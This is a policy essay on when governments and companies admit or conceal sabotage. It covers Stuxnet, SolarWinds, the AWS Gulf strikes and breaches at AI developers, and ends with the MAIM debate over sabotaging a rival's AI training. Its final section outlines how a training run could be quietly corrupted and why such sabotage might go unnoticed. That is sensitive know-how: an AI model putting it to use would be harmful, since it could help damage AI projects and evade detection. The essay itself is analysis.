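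Even the claim of attempted sabotage goes beyond the published evidence. In its technical account, CNCERT describes software for keeping access, communicating and stealing data, but identifies no component built to disrupt clocks. CNCERT says the attackers tried to attack the new timing system but doesn't explain what they meant to do there. Access obtained for spying can later be used for sabotage, so the ministry's fear is reasonable. But Lin's phrase about preparing for large-scale sabotage is an interpretation of the attackers' intentions.

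A government risks much less by announcing a foiled intrusion than by admitting damage. From the announcement, an expelled attacker learns mainly that the defenders have identified him. The security service can take credit, and the public has no loss to avenge. If the government admitted damage, the attacker would learn how much harm he had done, other rivals would see a weakness, and people at home would ask who had failed to protect the program. By describing harm that might have followed, China can accuse the United States of something much more serious than spying without any of these consequences.

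Admitting theft is embarrassing, yet China has now done so several times, including for military targets. But a stolen file remains on the victim's computer, and the program that produced it can continue as before. China has also limited what it reveals about these thefts. It has not named the company whose mail server the attackers controlled, so outsiders cannot tell which weapons the company worked on. An obscure association made the accusation in that case, while the ministry publicly made the accusation itself in the case of a scientific institute with a large civilian role.

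The delays support the same conclusion. China announced the attacks on the Winter Games within about two months, but it waited two years after the theft from the military company ended and 15 months after the last dated theft from the time centre. By then investigators had probably closed the routes that the attackers used. The Games were also a public event with no military secrets to protect. With so few cases, though, China may have announced some attacks later because they were harder to investigate.

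It is possible that China has admitted no successful sabotage because it has suffered none, or has not detected any. Its silence is poor evidence for that, however. Let s be the probability, before considering the silence, that China has detected damaging sabotage, and h the probability that it would hide such an attack. The probability that it is hiding one, given that it has announced none, is

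sh / (sh + 1 − s).

If s is 0.3 and China would hide nine attacks in ten, its silence lowers the probability only from 30 per cent to about 28. If China would hide only one in ten, the probability would fall to about 4 per cent. China's accusations since 2022 show that it is willing to publicise thefts and foiled attacks. They are weak support for the 4 per cent figure, though, because China has never publicly attributed damage such as a failed missile test or a ruined production line to the United States.

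## What it costs to hide sabotage from one's own institutions and allies

A government that hides sabotage from its enemies and the public usually also hides it from most of the people who work for it. The engineers who run the damaged machines, the managers of similar plants and the allies who own the same equipment hear either the official story or nothing, and make their decisions on that basis.

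### Engineers who blame the design

Suppose that engineers put the probability that a new centrifuge design is sound at 0.7. A sound design suffers heavy failures with probability 0.2, and a flawed one with probability 0.8. The machines then fail heavily. If nobody considers sabotage, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a new probability of

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37.

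The engineers now think that the design is probably flawed.

Suppose they had assumed a 50 per cent chance of sabotage. Sabotage would raise a sound design's probability of heavy failure to 0.8 and leave a flawed design's unchanged. A sound design would then fail heavily with probability 0.5 overall, and their belief in it would fall only to about 0.59 (0.35/0.59). If they knew that someone had sabotaged the machines, they could learn nothing about the design from the failures, and their belief would stay at 0.7.

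If a program redesigns any component that its engineers think is probably flawed, engineers who haven't considered sabotage will scrap a sound design. The saboteur can then break the replacement too.

A false explanation can do more harm than silence. Engineers who suspect sabotage will drop from 0.59 to 0.37 if their managers convince them that there was none. A story about faulty parts may calm the public, but engineers who believe it are more likely to misdiagnose the failure.

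Vićić and colleagues model this effect for a whole state. In their game, an attacker threatens sanctions unless the target abandons a program, and may also secretly distort the target's picture of how the program is going. Let b be the true probability that the program will succeed. The target cannot observe b, only a reading θ based on its results so far. Without an attack, θ equals b. With one, θ equals b/(1 + γ), where γ measures the strength of the distortion. If the target puts the probability of an attack at q, it estimates its chance of success as

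(1 − q)θ + q(1 + γ)θ.

It continues if this estimate, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the cost of the sanctions.

The table shows which programs the target would abandon under an attack that halves the reading (γ = 1), assuming a program is worth continuing only if its chance of success is above 40 per cent.

| Target's belief that it is under attack | It abandons programs with a true chance of success below |
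|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 100% | 40% |

A target that knows about the attack makes the right decision, and one that strongly expects it comes close. But suspicion can lead to bad decisions when there is no attack. A target that puts the chance of sabotage at 50 per cent, but has not been sabotaged, will continue with programs whose true chance of success is as low as 27 per cent. Suspicion can also make it hard for the attacker to stop. Once the target expects sabotage, the attacks achieve little, but ending them would leave the target overconfident.

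The model may overstate how long the effect lasts, because it keeps q fixed after bad results. If all values of b were equally likely at the start, a bad result would be evidence of an attack, and a target that had put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent should raise it to 67 per cent.

In the model, the attack goes undetected and the target state has a single set of beliefs. When leaders detect an attack and tell nobody, they and their staff believe different things. The leaders know that the readings are wrong, so they will not cancel the program because they wrongly think it cannot succeed. But the staff who choose the components, interpret the tests and write the reports still do not know about the attack, so the attacker keeps part of the advantage of an undetected operation.

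### Blame and dismissals in Iran

Sanger (2012) reports in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that when Stuxnet began making Iran's centrifuges spin out of control in 2008, American intercepts showed the Iranians were "mystified about the cause". After a few failures, they would shut down a whole cascade to examine every machine in it. Rumors circulated at the IAEA that they had stopped trusting their instruments and had posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw. One participant in the operation said the failures were meant to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid", and that this worked. An official added that Iran had "fired people".

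According to Sanger, the Iranians were looking for signs of sabotage when they shut down the cascades. At least some of them therefore suspected something other than their own incompetence, which complicates the participant's claim. They were probably unsure, and in the model that uncertainty would have weakened the attack.

The evidence for the dismissals is also thin. Sanger's sources were anonymous officials, some of whom had helped run the operation and had reason to present it as clever. He names nobody who lost a job. He repeated the story in GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), and Vićić and colleagues rely on his article, so neither independently confirms it. Langner wrote that his team had already discussed the likelihood that operators "would have been fired or worse", which might have made it hard to recruit replacements, but the team inferred this from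 how the worm worked.

Iran probably dismissed these people because it did not yet know about the worm, not because it was hiding it. But a government that knew about the sabotage and publicly blamed operator error would knowingly do the same harm. It might even have to punish some operators to make the story believable.

Vićić and colleagues suggest that self-doubt helped bring Iran to the negotiating table, though they accept that nobody can know what would have happened without it. But by late 2010 Natanz was producing more enriched uranium each month, so Iran's leaders do not seem to have given up on their scientists.

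They also argue that the effect was fading later, because Iranian officials responded to the 2020 fire and the 2021 blackout by accusing others instead of blaming themselves. This evidence is weaker than it looks. They write that Iran accused Israel immediately after the fire, but Iran took 52 days to allege sabotage. A bomb that wrecks a building is also much easier to recognise as an attack than software that makes working machines seem faulty, so Iran might have blamed foreigners in 2020 even if it had not known about Stuxnet.

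The unfinished reactor at Arak is a better example. In 2014 Zarif told The New York Times that someone had tried to sabotage its cooling system and that Iranian scientists had detected the attempt, according to Derasat's *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks*. If he was right, scientists who knew their program was a target caught an attack before it did damage. American officials would not say whether they had been involved.

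### Suspicion of loyal staff

A state that suspects sabotage but doesn't know how it happened may start looking for traitors. Rovner et al. write that colleagues "start to question each other's competence and loyalty", and that this mistrust may matter more than the physical damage.

In early October 2010, Iran's intelligence minister, Heydar Moslehi, announced the arrest of several spies he linked to the cyberattack. Mail & Guardian's *Iran ‘detains western spies’ after cyber attack* (2010) took this as a sign that the worm had alarmed the government more than officials had admitted. A week later, according to Dareini's *Iran acknowledges espionage at nuke facilities* (2010), Salehi said that Western governments had obtained secrets from some nuclear staff by promising them money. He said that tighter security and better privileges for workers had ended the spying.

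Some of those arrested may have been guilty. But Sanger's sources say the attackers relied on "both spies and unwitting accomplices" to get the worm into Natanz, often on removable drives. An engineer who unknowingly carried in an infected drive would look much like a spy to an investigator. Colleagues who didn't know how the worm travelled couldn't defend him or guard against making the same mistake.

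The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's nuclear chief acknowledges espionage at facilities* reports that Salehi also said Iran had restricted access to information inside its nuclear facilities. This limits what a spy can steal, but it also makes it harder for engineers in one hall to learn that machines in the next are failing in the same way. Such a pattern may be the best clue that the cause is sabotage.

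Accusations can persist after the evidence for them has failed. Space War's *Iran halts Western spying on its nuke plants* reports that in November 2008 Iran's judiciary cleared a former nuclear negotiator, Hossein Mousavian, of spying for the West. His case concerned secrets rather than sabotage, and unlike an ordinary technician, he had a public reputation.

The penalties have since become harsher. In August 2025 Iran executed Rouzbeh Vadi, a researcher at its Atomic Energy Organization, for passing nuclear information to Israel, according to L'Orient Today's *Iranian executed for spying for Israel was a nuclear scientist*. In 2026 it hanged another employee of the organization, Mehdi Farid, whom it accused of trying to sabotage the internal network with an infected flash drive. Iran Human Rights' *Mehdi Farid, Fourth Man Hanged for Israeli Intelligence Espionage in 2026* (2026) says a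 court first sentenced him to ten years in prison, and another sentenced him to death after a retrial in July 2025, a month after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Outsiders cannot tell whether either man was guilty, but an engineer who finds a strange file on his own flash drive now has a strong reason not to report it.

### Other sites and sister agencies

A weakness at one plant often exists at others. In July 2009, almost a year before Stuxnet was discovered, an engineer using the name Behrooz wrote on a public Siemens forum that every computer at his company was producing the same error. Hot Air's *An unprecedented look at Stuxnet, the world's first digital weapon* (2014) identifies the company as Neda, an Iranian firm that the worm had infected two weeks earlier. Behrooz had noticed that the problem spread when he moved files on a flash drive but not on a DVD,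 and he suspected a virus. His observations would have helped anyone trying to explain the failures at Natanz. He may have asked on a public forum because he knew of nobody in Iran who was collecting such reports.

The United States had a similar failure in 2020 with the SolarWinds hack, which Washington linked to Russia. The Justice Department noticed the intrusion in late May, when a server running a trial version of SolarWinds software began sending unusual traffic to an unfamiliar system. According to Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, the department did not realise what it had found. It informed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. But the NSA, which has far more experience of foreign hackers, did not hear about this early breach until January 2021, weeks after the whole campaign had become public,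 when it came up on a call among staff of several agencies, according to techspiro5's *The DOJ discovered the SolarWinds breach months before it was made public* (2023).

Meanwhile, the hackers were inside at least eight other federal agencies, including the Defense Department and the Treasury, without those agencies knowing, according to beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*. ProPublica found that the hackers also took data from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear warheads.

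Secrecy was only part of the problem, because for the first few months the Justice Department did not understand the intrusion well enough to give a clear warning. Later, as suspicion grew, officials stopped talking to the outside experts they usually consulted. A former government worker quoted in Pixel Envy's *Inside the SolarWinds Breach* says that people who were normally "very chatty were hush-hush", at a time when "no one had a handle on it". Those experts might have recognised the pattern sooner, because some of them were seeing the same intruder at private companies. The hackers were spying, but a saboteur with the same access and six more months could have done much more damage.

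### Overclassification

Jason Healey and Robert Jervis of Columbia University explain in an article for the Modern War Institute why such gaps are common. When the article was written, more than 2.6 million Americans held at least a secret clearance, but Healey and Jervis estimate that only a few dozen were cleared to know everything the United States and a particular adversary were doing to each other in cyberspace. The heads of the FBI and CISA did not routinely hear about the CIA's covert actions or most of the military's offensive cyber operations. The rules also forbade cleared staff to read leaked secrets, so officials could know less than newspaper readers.

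Healey and Jervis are mainly concerned with a state's secrecy about its own attacks, but that secrecy also affects its defences. In 2012 Iran wiped the hard drives of more than 30,000 computers in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Healey and Jervis point out that General Keith Alexander, then head of the NSA, often cited this attack without mentioning that similar malware had hit Iran's energy industry a few months before. An analyst who knew only about Iran's attack would think it was unprovoked, and would predict Iran's next move badly.

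If a sabotaged state retaliates in secret, the officials who guard its power grid or its ports will not know that the enemy has a new reason to attack. Healey and Jervis think that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea understand such exchanges even less well than the United States does, and suspect the United States of far more operations than it carries out. In the distortion model, a state that suspects too much sabotage excuses its own failures and persists with bad programs.

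### Allies with the same equipment

Saboteurs can learn about one country's machines by studying another's. Sanger reports that before attacking Natanz, the United States tested the worm on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered in 2003. These had the same Pakistani design as Iran's. Any other country using that design with similar controllers could have been vulnerable to a similar attack. If Iran had found the worm first and kept it secret, those countries could not have learned from its losses.

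Saboteurs can also strike one ally after another. Rovner and colleagues mention that Russia allegedly destroyed an ammunition depot in Bulgaria in 2011 that held artillery meant for Georgia, and attacked a Czech warehouse holding material meant for Ukraine in 2014. Both countries were in NATO. A firm finding of sabotage in Bulgaria would have given the Czechs three years to better protect arms bound for Russia's opponents. This shows the value of a warning, but it is not evidence that Bulgaria withheld one, because Bulgaria may not have known enough to warn anyone.

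A government has a selfish reason to hide sabotage from its allies, who may share fewer secrets with it once it admits that an enemy got into its program. But if they find out for themselves, they will doubt its honesty as well as its security, especially if the saboteur has attacked them in the meantime.

### After a cover-up fails

The government's own engineers will also trust it less if they learn that it lied to them. In the centrifuge example, engineers who trust the government keep their belief that the design is sound at 0.7 when it truthfully reports sabotage, and lower it to 0.37 when it truthfully reports none. Engineers who no longer trust it stay at 0.59 either way. They will be too doubtful of a sound design if there was sabotage and too loyal to one that may need replacing if there was none, and the government can no longer correct either mistake by telling the truth.

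Iran may have reached this point by the summer of 2025, when even some of its officials privately did not believe the public story of gas leaks.

Honest governments can also look as if they are covering up. In January 2021 the Justice Department said the SolarWinds hackers might have got into about 3 per cent of its Office 365 mailboxes. Techspiro5 reports that six months later the government announced the hackers had reached staff accounts at 27 US attorneys' offices. Investigators may have learned more in between, but people who have caught a government lying before are less likely to accept that explanation.

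### Warning insiders while misleading the public

A defender of secrecy can reply that a state could brief the people who need to know and give the public a different story. This would keep most of the benefits of secrecy, such as hiding the damage from the attacker, and avoid much of the harm described above.

A secret warning works best when few people need it and they can act on it without anyone noticing. A plant manager can order technicians to compare the software on every controller with a clean copy and call it routine maintenance. The technicians do not need to know that a sister plant has lost centrifuges. But if the remedy is to shut down every plant that uses a certain controller, thousands of people will ask why.

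The more people receive a warning, the less likely it is to stay secret. If each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others, a warning to 20 people has an 82 per cent chance of staying secret, and a warning to 300 has a 5 per cent chance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Security Leaks and Iranian Revenge* describes unauthorised leaks by officials as routine in Washington, whoever is president. Leaks are probably rarer where the penalty is death, but Iranian officials still talk to foreign reporters.

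Officials can reduce the risk of a leak by leaving out the reason for a warning, but people who receive many unexplained warnings tend to ignore them. Inventing a reason is more dangerous. If the real problem is infected software but a government tells its other plants that a batch of controllers was faulty, they will replace the controllers and then load the same software onto the new ones. A cover story for insiders therefore has to lead them to the right remedy.

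A government can also protect its engineers from blame without explaining why a program failed. After a series of failed missile tests, the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the United States was sabotaging them. Yet he continued to honour his missile scientists in public, with galas and new apartment towers, and once gave one of them a piggyback ride. Vićić and colleagues contrast this with the dismissals in Iran. It is uncertain whether the United States ever sabotaged North Korea's tests, and Kim may have had other reasons to flatter his scientists. But a leader who praises engineers after a failure shows that he does not blame them, while giving a foreign attacker little information.

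A restricted warning is hardest to manage when the saboteur had inside help, as Iranian officials suspected after the 2020 fire at Natanz. The culprits could then learn from a staff briefing how much investigators know. Investigators can warn other plants first and brief the damaged one only after making arrests. But this leaves the damaged plant's engineers, who most need to know why their machines failed, among the last to find out.

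## What was disclosed when AI companies and data centers were attacked

Private companies build most advanced AI and own most of the data centres that run it. When someone attacks one of these data centres, the company usually comments before any government does, and many of the people it addresses are customers whose own services have stopped working.

### Three explanations in a day and a half

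On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and several Gulf states. At about 4:30 p.m. on 1 March, a fire started at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations.

AWS first blamed a "localized power issue" in a notice posted at 5:19 p.m. local time, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted* (2026). At 9:41 p.m. it wrote that "objects" had struck the building, "creating sparks and fire", and that firefighters had cut the power. W.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) quotes a third notice, posted early on 3 March Gulf time (4:19 p.m. on 2 March in Amazon's home time zone). In it,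 AWS said that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that another had struck close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it.

AWS first blamed drones 35 hours after the notice about power and nearly 31 hours after the notice about objects. The Stack reported a delay of nearly 36 hours, which would be right if it counted from the strike.

The power notice was probably accurate but incomplete, and whoever wrote it may have known nothing more. The second notice is harder to judge, because AWS knew by then that something had hit the building from outside, in a country under drone attack. When Reuters asked about the strikes, the company would neither confirm nor deny a connection (webhosting.today, 2026). By writing "objects", AWS admitted an outside cause without calling it an attack, which in Baram's terms falls between partial concealment and disclosure without attribution.

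AWS may have been hiding what it knew, or it may not have been sure. Debris from an intercepted missile can also start a fire, and staff had to wait for the authorities' permission even to restore the power. The length of the delay doesn't show whether AWS was hiding something. Iran's government had far more to hide, yet it called the 2021 blackout at Natanz terrorism within about ten hours.

### Why AWS said more

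AWS could not hide the failure, because customers could see their own systems stop. It divides each region into several zones with independent power, so that customers' systems can keep running if one zone fails. But a second zone in the UAE failed late on 1 March, Pacific time. Customers could then no longer start new machines anywhere in the region, and the main storage service, designed to survive the loss of one zone, returned many errors. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that around 60 services were affected. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank told its customers that a regional IT disruption had taken down its app, but did not mention Amazon.

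These customers had to decide whether to wait or to rebuild their systems in another country. AWS advised them to restore from backups elsewhere before it mentioned drones, so they could act on the advice without knowing the cause. But knowing the cause helped them judge how long they might have to wait. In its 2 March statement, AWS said it expected recovery to be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage".

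Press questions probably had less influence. The Stack reports that Amazon declined to give any information outside its status page. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) also took the news from a company post.

The open war also meant AWS had little to lose by making the admission. The Emirati military had announced that Iran had fired 165 ballistic missiles and more than 540 drones at the country, so AWS revealed no secret by saying that some of them had hit their targets. As a cloud-computing company, it also faced no public demand to retaliate, unlike a government in the blame game.

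### Who named the attacker and who named the victim

AWS's statement blamed drones and "the ongoing conflict in the Middle East" but did not name Iran. Bahrain's interior ministry did blame Iran after another strike a month later. In a 1 April post reproduced by Hit 96.7 (2026), it announced that crews were putting out a fire at "a facility of a company" caused by "Iranian aggression", but it did not identify the company or describe the damage. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that the company was Amazon, which declined to comment on any specific strike.

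Amazon and Bahrain each had a reason for what they left out. Amazon sells services across the region and gains nothing from accusing a government. Bahrain wants foreign companies to invest there. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that Iran may have wanted to ruin the Gulf's reputation as a safe place for foreign companies. An official statement naming Amazon would have helped Iran do that.

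Iran publicized the attacks. The Fars news agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out what part such centres play in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. AWS would not comment on the Iranian claim, and Kahn found no public information on whether the strikes had affected military work.

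If Fars gave the real purpose of the strikes, a comment from AWS or the Pentagon about military systems would have given Iran the damage assessment it wanted. The outages made the harm to banks and delivery apps obvious but revealed little about military users, who could have moved their work elsewhere without telling anyone. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites handled military work, and sees the strikes mostly as a message to supporters of American military power. Fars may therefore have added the intelligence motive afterwards to make a civilian target look legitimate.

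### Less disclosure as the war went on

AWS became less forthcoming after March. On 23 March a spokesperson confirmed that "drone activity" had disrupted the Bahrain region again, but only after Reuters asked (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). In April AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain, which put the whole region out of service.

On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said their cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not responded when Kamiar (2026) reported the claim in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. NDTV reports that they were also silent after a later claim. According to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, the latest entry on the AWS status page was still from 30 April and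 was about the UAE.

The Guards released detailed satellite images of two damaged sites. According to OODA Loop's summary, Bloomberg then checked them against coarser European images, which confirmed that both sites were damaged but did not show how badly. Outsiders therefore had only Iran's word for the extent of the destruction.

AWS said on 15 September that it could not recover any data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved. Markovic does not establish whether the July strikes or earlier ones caused the loss.

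The need to inform customers explains this sequence fairly well. In early March, thousands of organisations had to decide what to do with running systems. By July, the Bahrain region had been offline for three months, so a new strike changed little for them. In September, they needed to know that their data would never come back. A wish to deny Iran a damage assessment would also explain the silence in July. The two motives are hard to separate because they strengthened and weakened at the same times.

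In its first-quarter report to investors, Amazon (2026) listed "charges associated with damaged data centers in the Middle East" among its other operating expenses. It combined these charges with asset impairments and other items into a net figure of $447 million, so readers cannot tell how much the strikes cost. That figure was less than 2 per cent of the quarter's operating income of $23.9 billion.

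These were commercial sites hit in an open war by an enemy that boasted about the attacks. A closed weapons laboratory has no paying customers who would notice if it stopped working, and its attacker usually keeps quiet. The Amazon case therefore shows how much a victim can withhold even when nearly everything favours disclosure.

### Intrusions into AI developers

AI developers have more freedom over what to disclose when someone breaks into their networks, because outsiders may see nothing. Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. Executives told staff and the board that April, but not the public. They also did not inform the FBI, because they did not think the hacker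 was connected to a foreign government, Fortune (2024) reports.

The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting. It reported that executives had stayed silent because the hacker took no information about customers or partners. Most employees may have thought the matter minor.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. His memo illustrates a problem with letting victims decide whether to report an attack. OpenAI concluded on its own that the hacker was a private individual, and because it told no law enforcement agency, nobody with access to intelligence on foreign hackers could check that conclusion.

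OpenAI was much more open about a later theft that mattered less to its technology. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's developer website, discovered that an attacker had copied some of its data. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected records on 25 November. The next day OpenAI published a notice and began telling the customers whose names and email addresses were among the records. Those customers, like the SingHealth patients, had a much stronger reason to be told than anyone outside OpenAI had to hear about the earlier theft from its engineers' forum.

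DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, suffered an attack closer to sabotage. On 27 January 2025, as its chatbot was becoming popular around the world, it announced that it was restricting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks", but named no attacker. Within days Chinese state media quoted security researchers who had traced attacking computers to the United States, although hackers anywhere can use American machines. DeepSeek could not easily have hidden the disruption from people trying to sign up. If a shortage of servers contributed, blaming an attack was also less embarrassing than admitting to the shortage.

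In these three cases, the companies readily disclosed what users could notice or be harmed by, and OpenAI withheld news of the one intrusion that involved its own research. But the cases don't show what a developer would say if an intruder had ruined a training run, because two were thefts and DeepSeek reported an interruption to its service but no damage to its models.

### Duties to tell a government and duties to tell the public

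Several laws now limit a company's freedom to choose whether to disclose an attack. Most require the company to inform officials, who may then keep the report secret.

| Rule | Who must be told | Deadline | Does the public find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule, adopted in 2023 | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after the company judges a cyber incident material | Yes, unless the Attorney General delays it |
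| US critical-infrastructure law, passed in 2022 | The cybersecurity agency CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | No; reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests |
| California's frontier AI law, effective January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only through anonymised summaries |
| China's incident-reporting measures, effective November 2025 | Regulators and, for critical infrastructure, the police | One hour for critical infrastructure, four for most other network operators | The measures do not require it |

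Only the securities rule is meant to inform the public, and it has wide gaps. It applies only to companies with publicly traded securities, and Amazon still counted OpenAI and Anthropic as private companies at the end of March 2026. It covers unauthorised events in a company's information systems, so it doesn't cover a drone strike. A very large company may also decide that an incident is too small to matter to investors, even if it matters a great deal to a rival government.

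A company that does have to file must disclose the attack, but it need not name the attacker or give technical details that would hamper its response. The Attorney General can postpone the filing by 30 days if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, then by another 30. In extraordinary cases, the Attorney General can add 60 more days on national-security grounds, for a total of 120. Any further delay would require an exemption from the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company can't invoke the delay itself, so it must persuade the government before it can cite national security as a reason not to file.

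The critical-infrastructure law will not take effect for companies until CISA issues a final rule. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and set a new target of May 2026.

If an intruder steals or alters a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, California's law requires a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Sabotage that quietly made a model worse at its work would not meet that condition, nor would the breach in which a hacker read OpenAI's forum. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting but was not due to take effect until 2027.

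The Gulf strikes offer slight evidence of the same division between what officials and the public are told. In its September notice on the UAE, AWS wrote that it had "notified the relevant authorities", without saying what it had told them. China's rules require operators to make such reports very quickly. Officials there can learn of an attack on a major network within an hour, long before its operator has worked out the cause, and can then decide whether anyone else should be told.

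## Would the United States or China admit sabotage of its AI program?

No state appears to have publicly reported that a rival wrecked one of its AI training runs, so any answer has to come from other kinds of attack. The question matters because some strategists want to use sabotage to keep the peace. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that a state would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival alone reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly every mental task. They also argued that fear of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying.

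Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the clearest trigger for sabotage would be a large fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without human help. David Abecassis's essay for MIRI, *Refining MAIM*, describes the planned responses as a ladder that starts with covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The target could back down at each step. The plan assumes that the target notices the attack, understands what provoked it and would rather stop than retaliate or work faster.

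Critics doubt several of these assumptions. A nuclear missile attack is obvious and its origin is clear, but Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI could help an attacker imitate another country's code and habits. They also think the target might deter the saboteur, and they say the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

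Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states cannot see each other's progress well enough to know when to strike. They might miss a breakthrough, or mistake chips stockpiled to run a national cloud service for a bid for superintelligence. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less equipment than its American counterparts. States that fear sabotage also have a reason to make their programs look less advanced than they are.

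Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever the saboteur is. They add that if talks fail to make the limits clear, the target can learn from early attacks that it has crossed a line. The first argument holds even if the target never learns who attacked it, since a ruined model is useless either way. The second requires the target to recognise the attack and connect it to what it was doing, because engineers who think they have found a software bug will fix it and carry on.

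### A corrupted training run

Developers train a large model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's weights. An intruder who quietly altered the data or the calculations could make the finished model worse. MIRI points out that developers track performance closely during the main stage of training, so they might well notice. They could then return to an earlier saved version, losing some time and computing power but not the whole model.

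The United States or China might not recognise sabotage of its AI program, because faulty chips, bad data and programming errors also spoil training runs. The fast16 malware exploited similar doubts in explosives simulations. Engineers would probably find it harder to detect an attack that weakened a model at a few tasks than one that lowered its overall performance.

Outsiders would see at most a late or disappointing release. Suppose sabotage delays a release 80 per cent of the time and 40 per cent of other releases are also late. An observer who thought there was a 2 per cent chance of sabotage should raise that estimate to only about 4 per cent after a delay.

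A target that discovered the sabotage would therefore most likely conceal it completely. The attack would leave no visible damage to explain, and a saboteur who wanted to remain hidden would not announce it. A developer that had to explain a delay could blame technical problems or further testing, and few people would question it. Iran admitted damage to its centrifuges only after security companies and inspectors had exposed much of the story, and no international inspectors monitor AI training runs.

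### A destructive cyberattack

An attacker could instead erase stored data or damage machines, for example by interfering with a data centre's power or cooling. The operators would notice the failure almost at once and would probably learn within days that someone had caused it. Identifying the attacker could take much longer.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would destroy all of a country's AI hardware, since even Stuxnet left most of the centrifuges at Natanz intact. AI hardware varies and belongs to different organisations, and operators who notice an attack can switch off the power. The target would therefore probably suffer a partial loss, which is easier to hide than a total one.

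How much outsiders learned would depend on whether the machines also served customers. If they did, the company would have to explain an outage within hours, as Amazon did in the Gulf. It would probably report a technical failure first and an attack later, and leave the government to name the attacker. If the machines only trained models, no customers would notice. Suppliers might see unusual orders for replacement parts and staff might talk, but the company could stay silent for months.

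### A physical strike

The owner of a data centre hit by a missile would know the cause. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres are too big and produce too much heat for developers to put them underground easily. Because neighbours would see the smoke, the target would have to admit the attack and would probably name the attacker, while understating the damage, as Russia did after Operation Spiderweb. But if an insider planted a bomb and the damage looked like the result of an electrical fire, the owner could report an electrical fire instead of sabotage.

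The American government could limit what satellite images reveal about a bombed data centre in the United States by asking satellite companies to restrict them. It made a similar request in 2026, after Iran began striking American bases in the Middle East. Two of the largest commercial satellite companies agreed to limit, delay or withhold images of the region for the government, their biggest customer, according to *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), a Washington Post analysis reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer.

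Foreign governments could still publish their own images, as Iranian news agencies did. But a picture of a burnt roof does not show how many chips survived or whether the company had saved a copy of its newest model elsewhere, so the company could describe the physical damage accurately and still hide how far the attack had set back its research.

### The American record

In 2008 an infected flash drive carried malware into American military computers in the Middle East. The malware spread undetected through classified and unclassified networks and could send data to servers under foreign control, according to The Washington Times (2010). The Defense Department launched a large clean-up called Operation Buckshot Yankee and suddenly banned flash drives, but kept the breach classified.

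It disclosed the breach about two years late, on 25 August 2010, by releasing a magazine article by William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary. Lynn called it the most significant breach ever of American military computers (Daniel, 2010, *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures*). But he did not say which foreign intelligence agency was responsible or whether it had stolen anything, according to Channel Daily News. In Baram's terms, this was disclosure without attribution.

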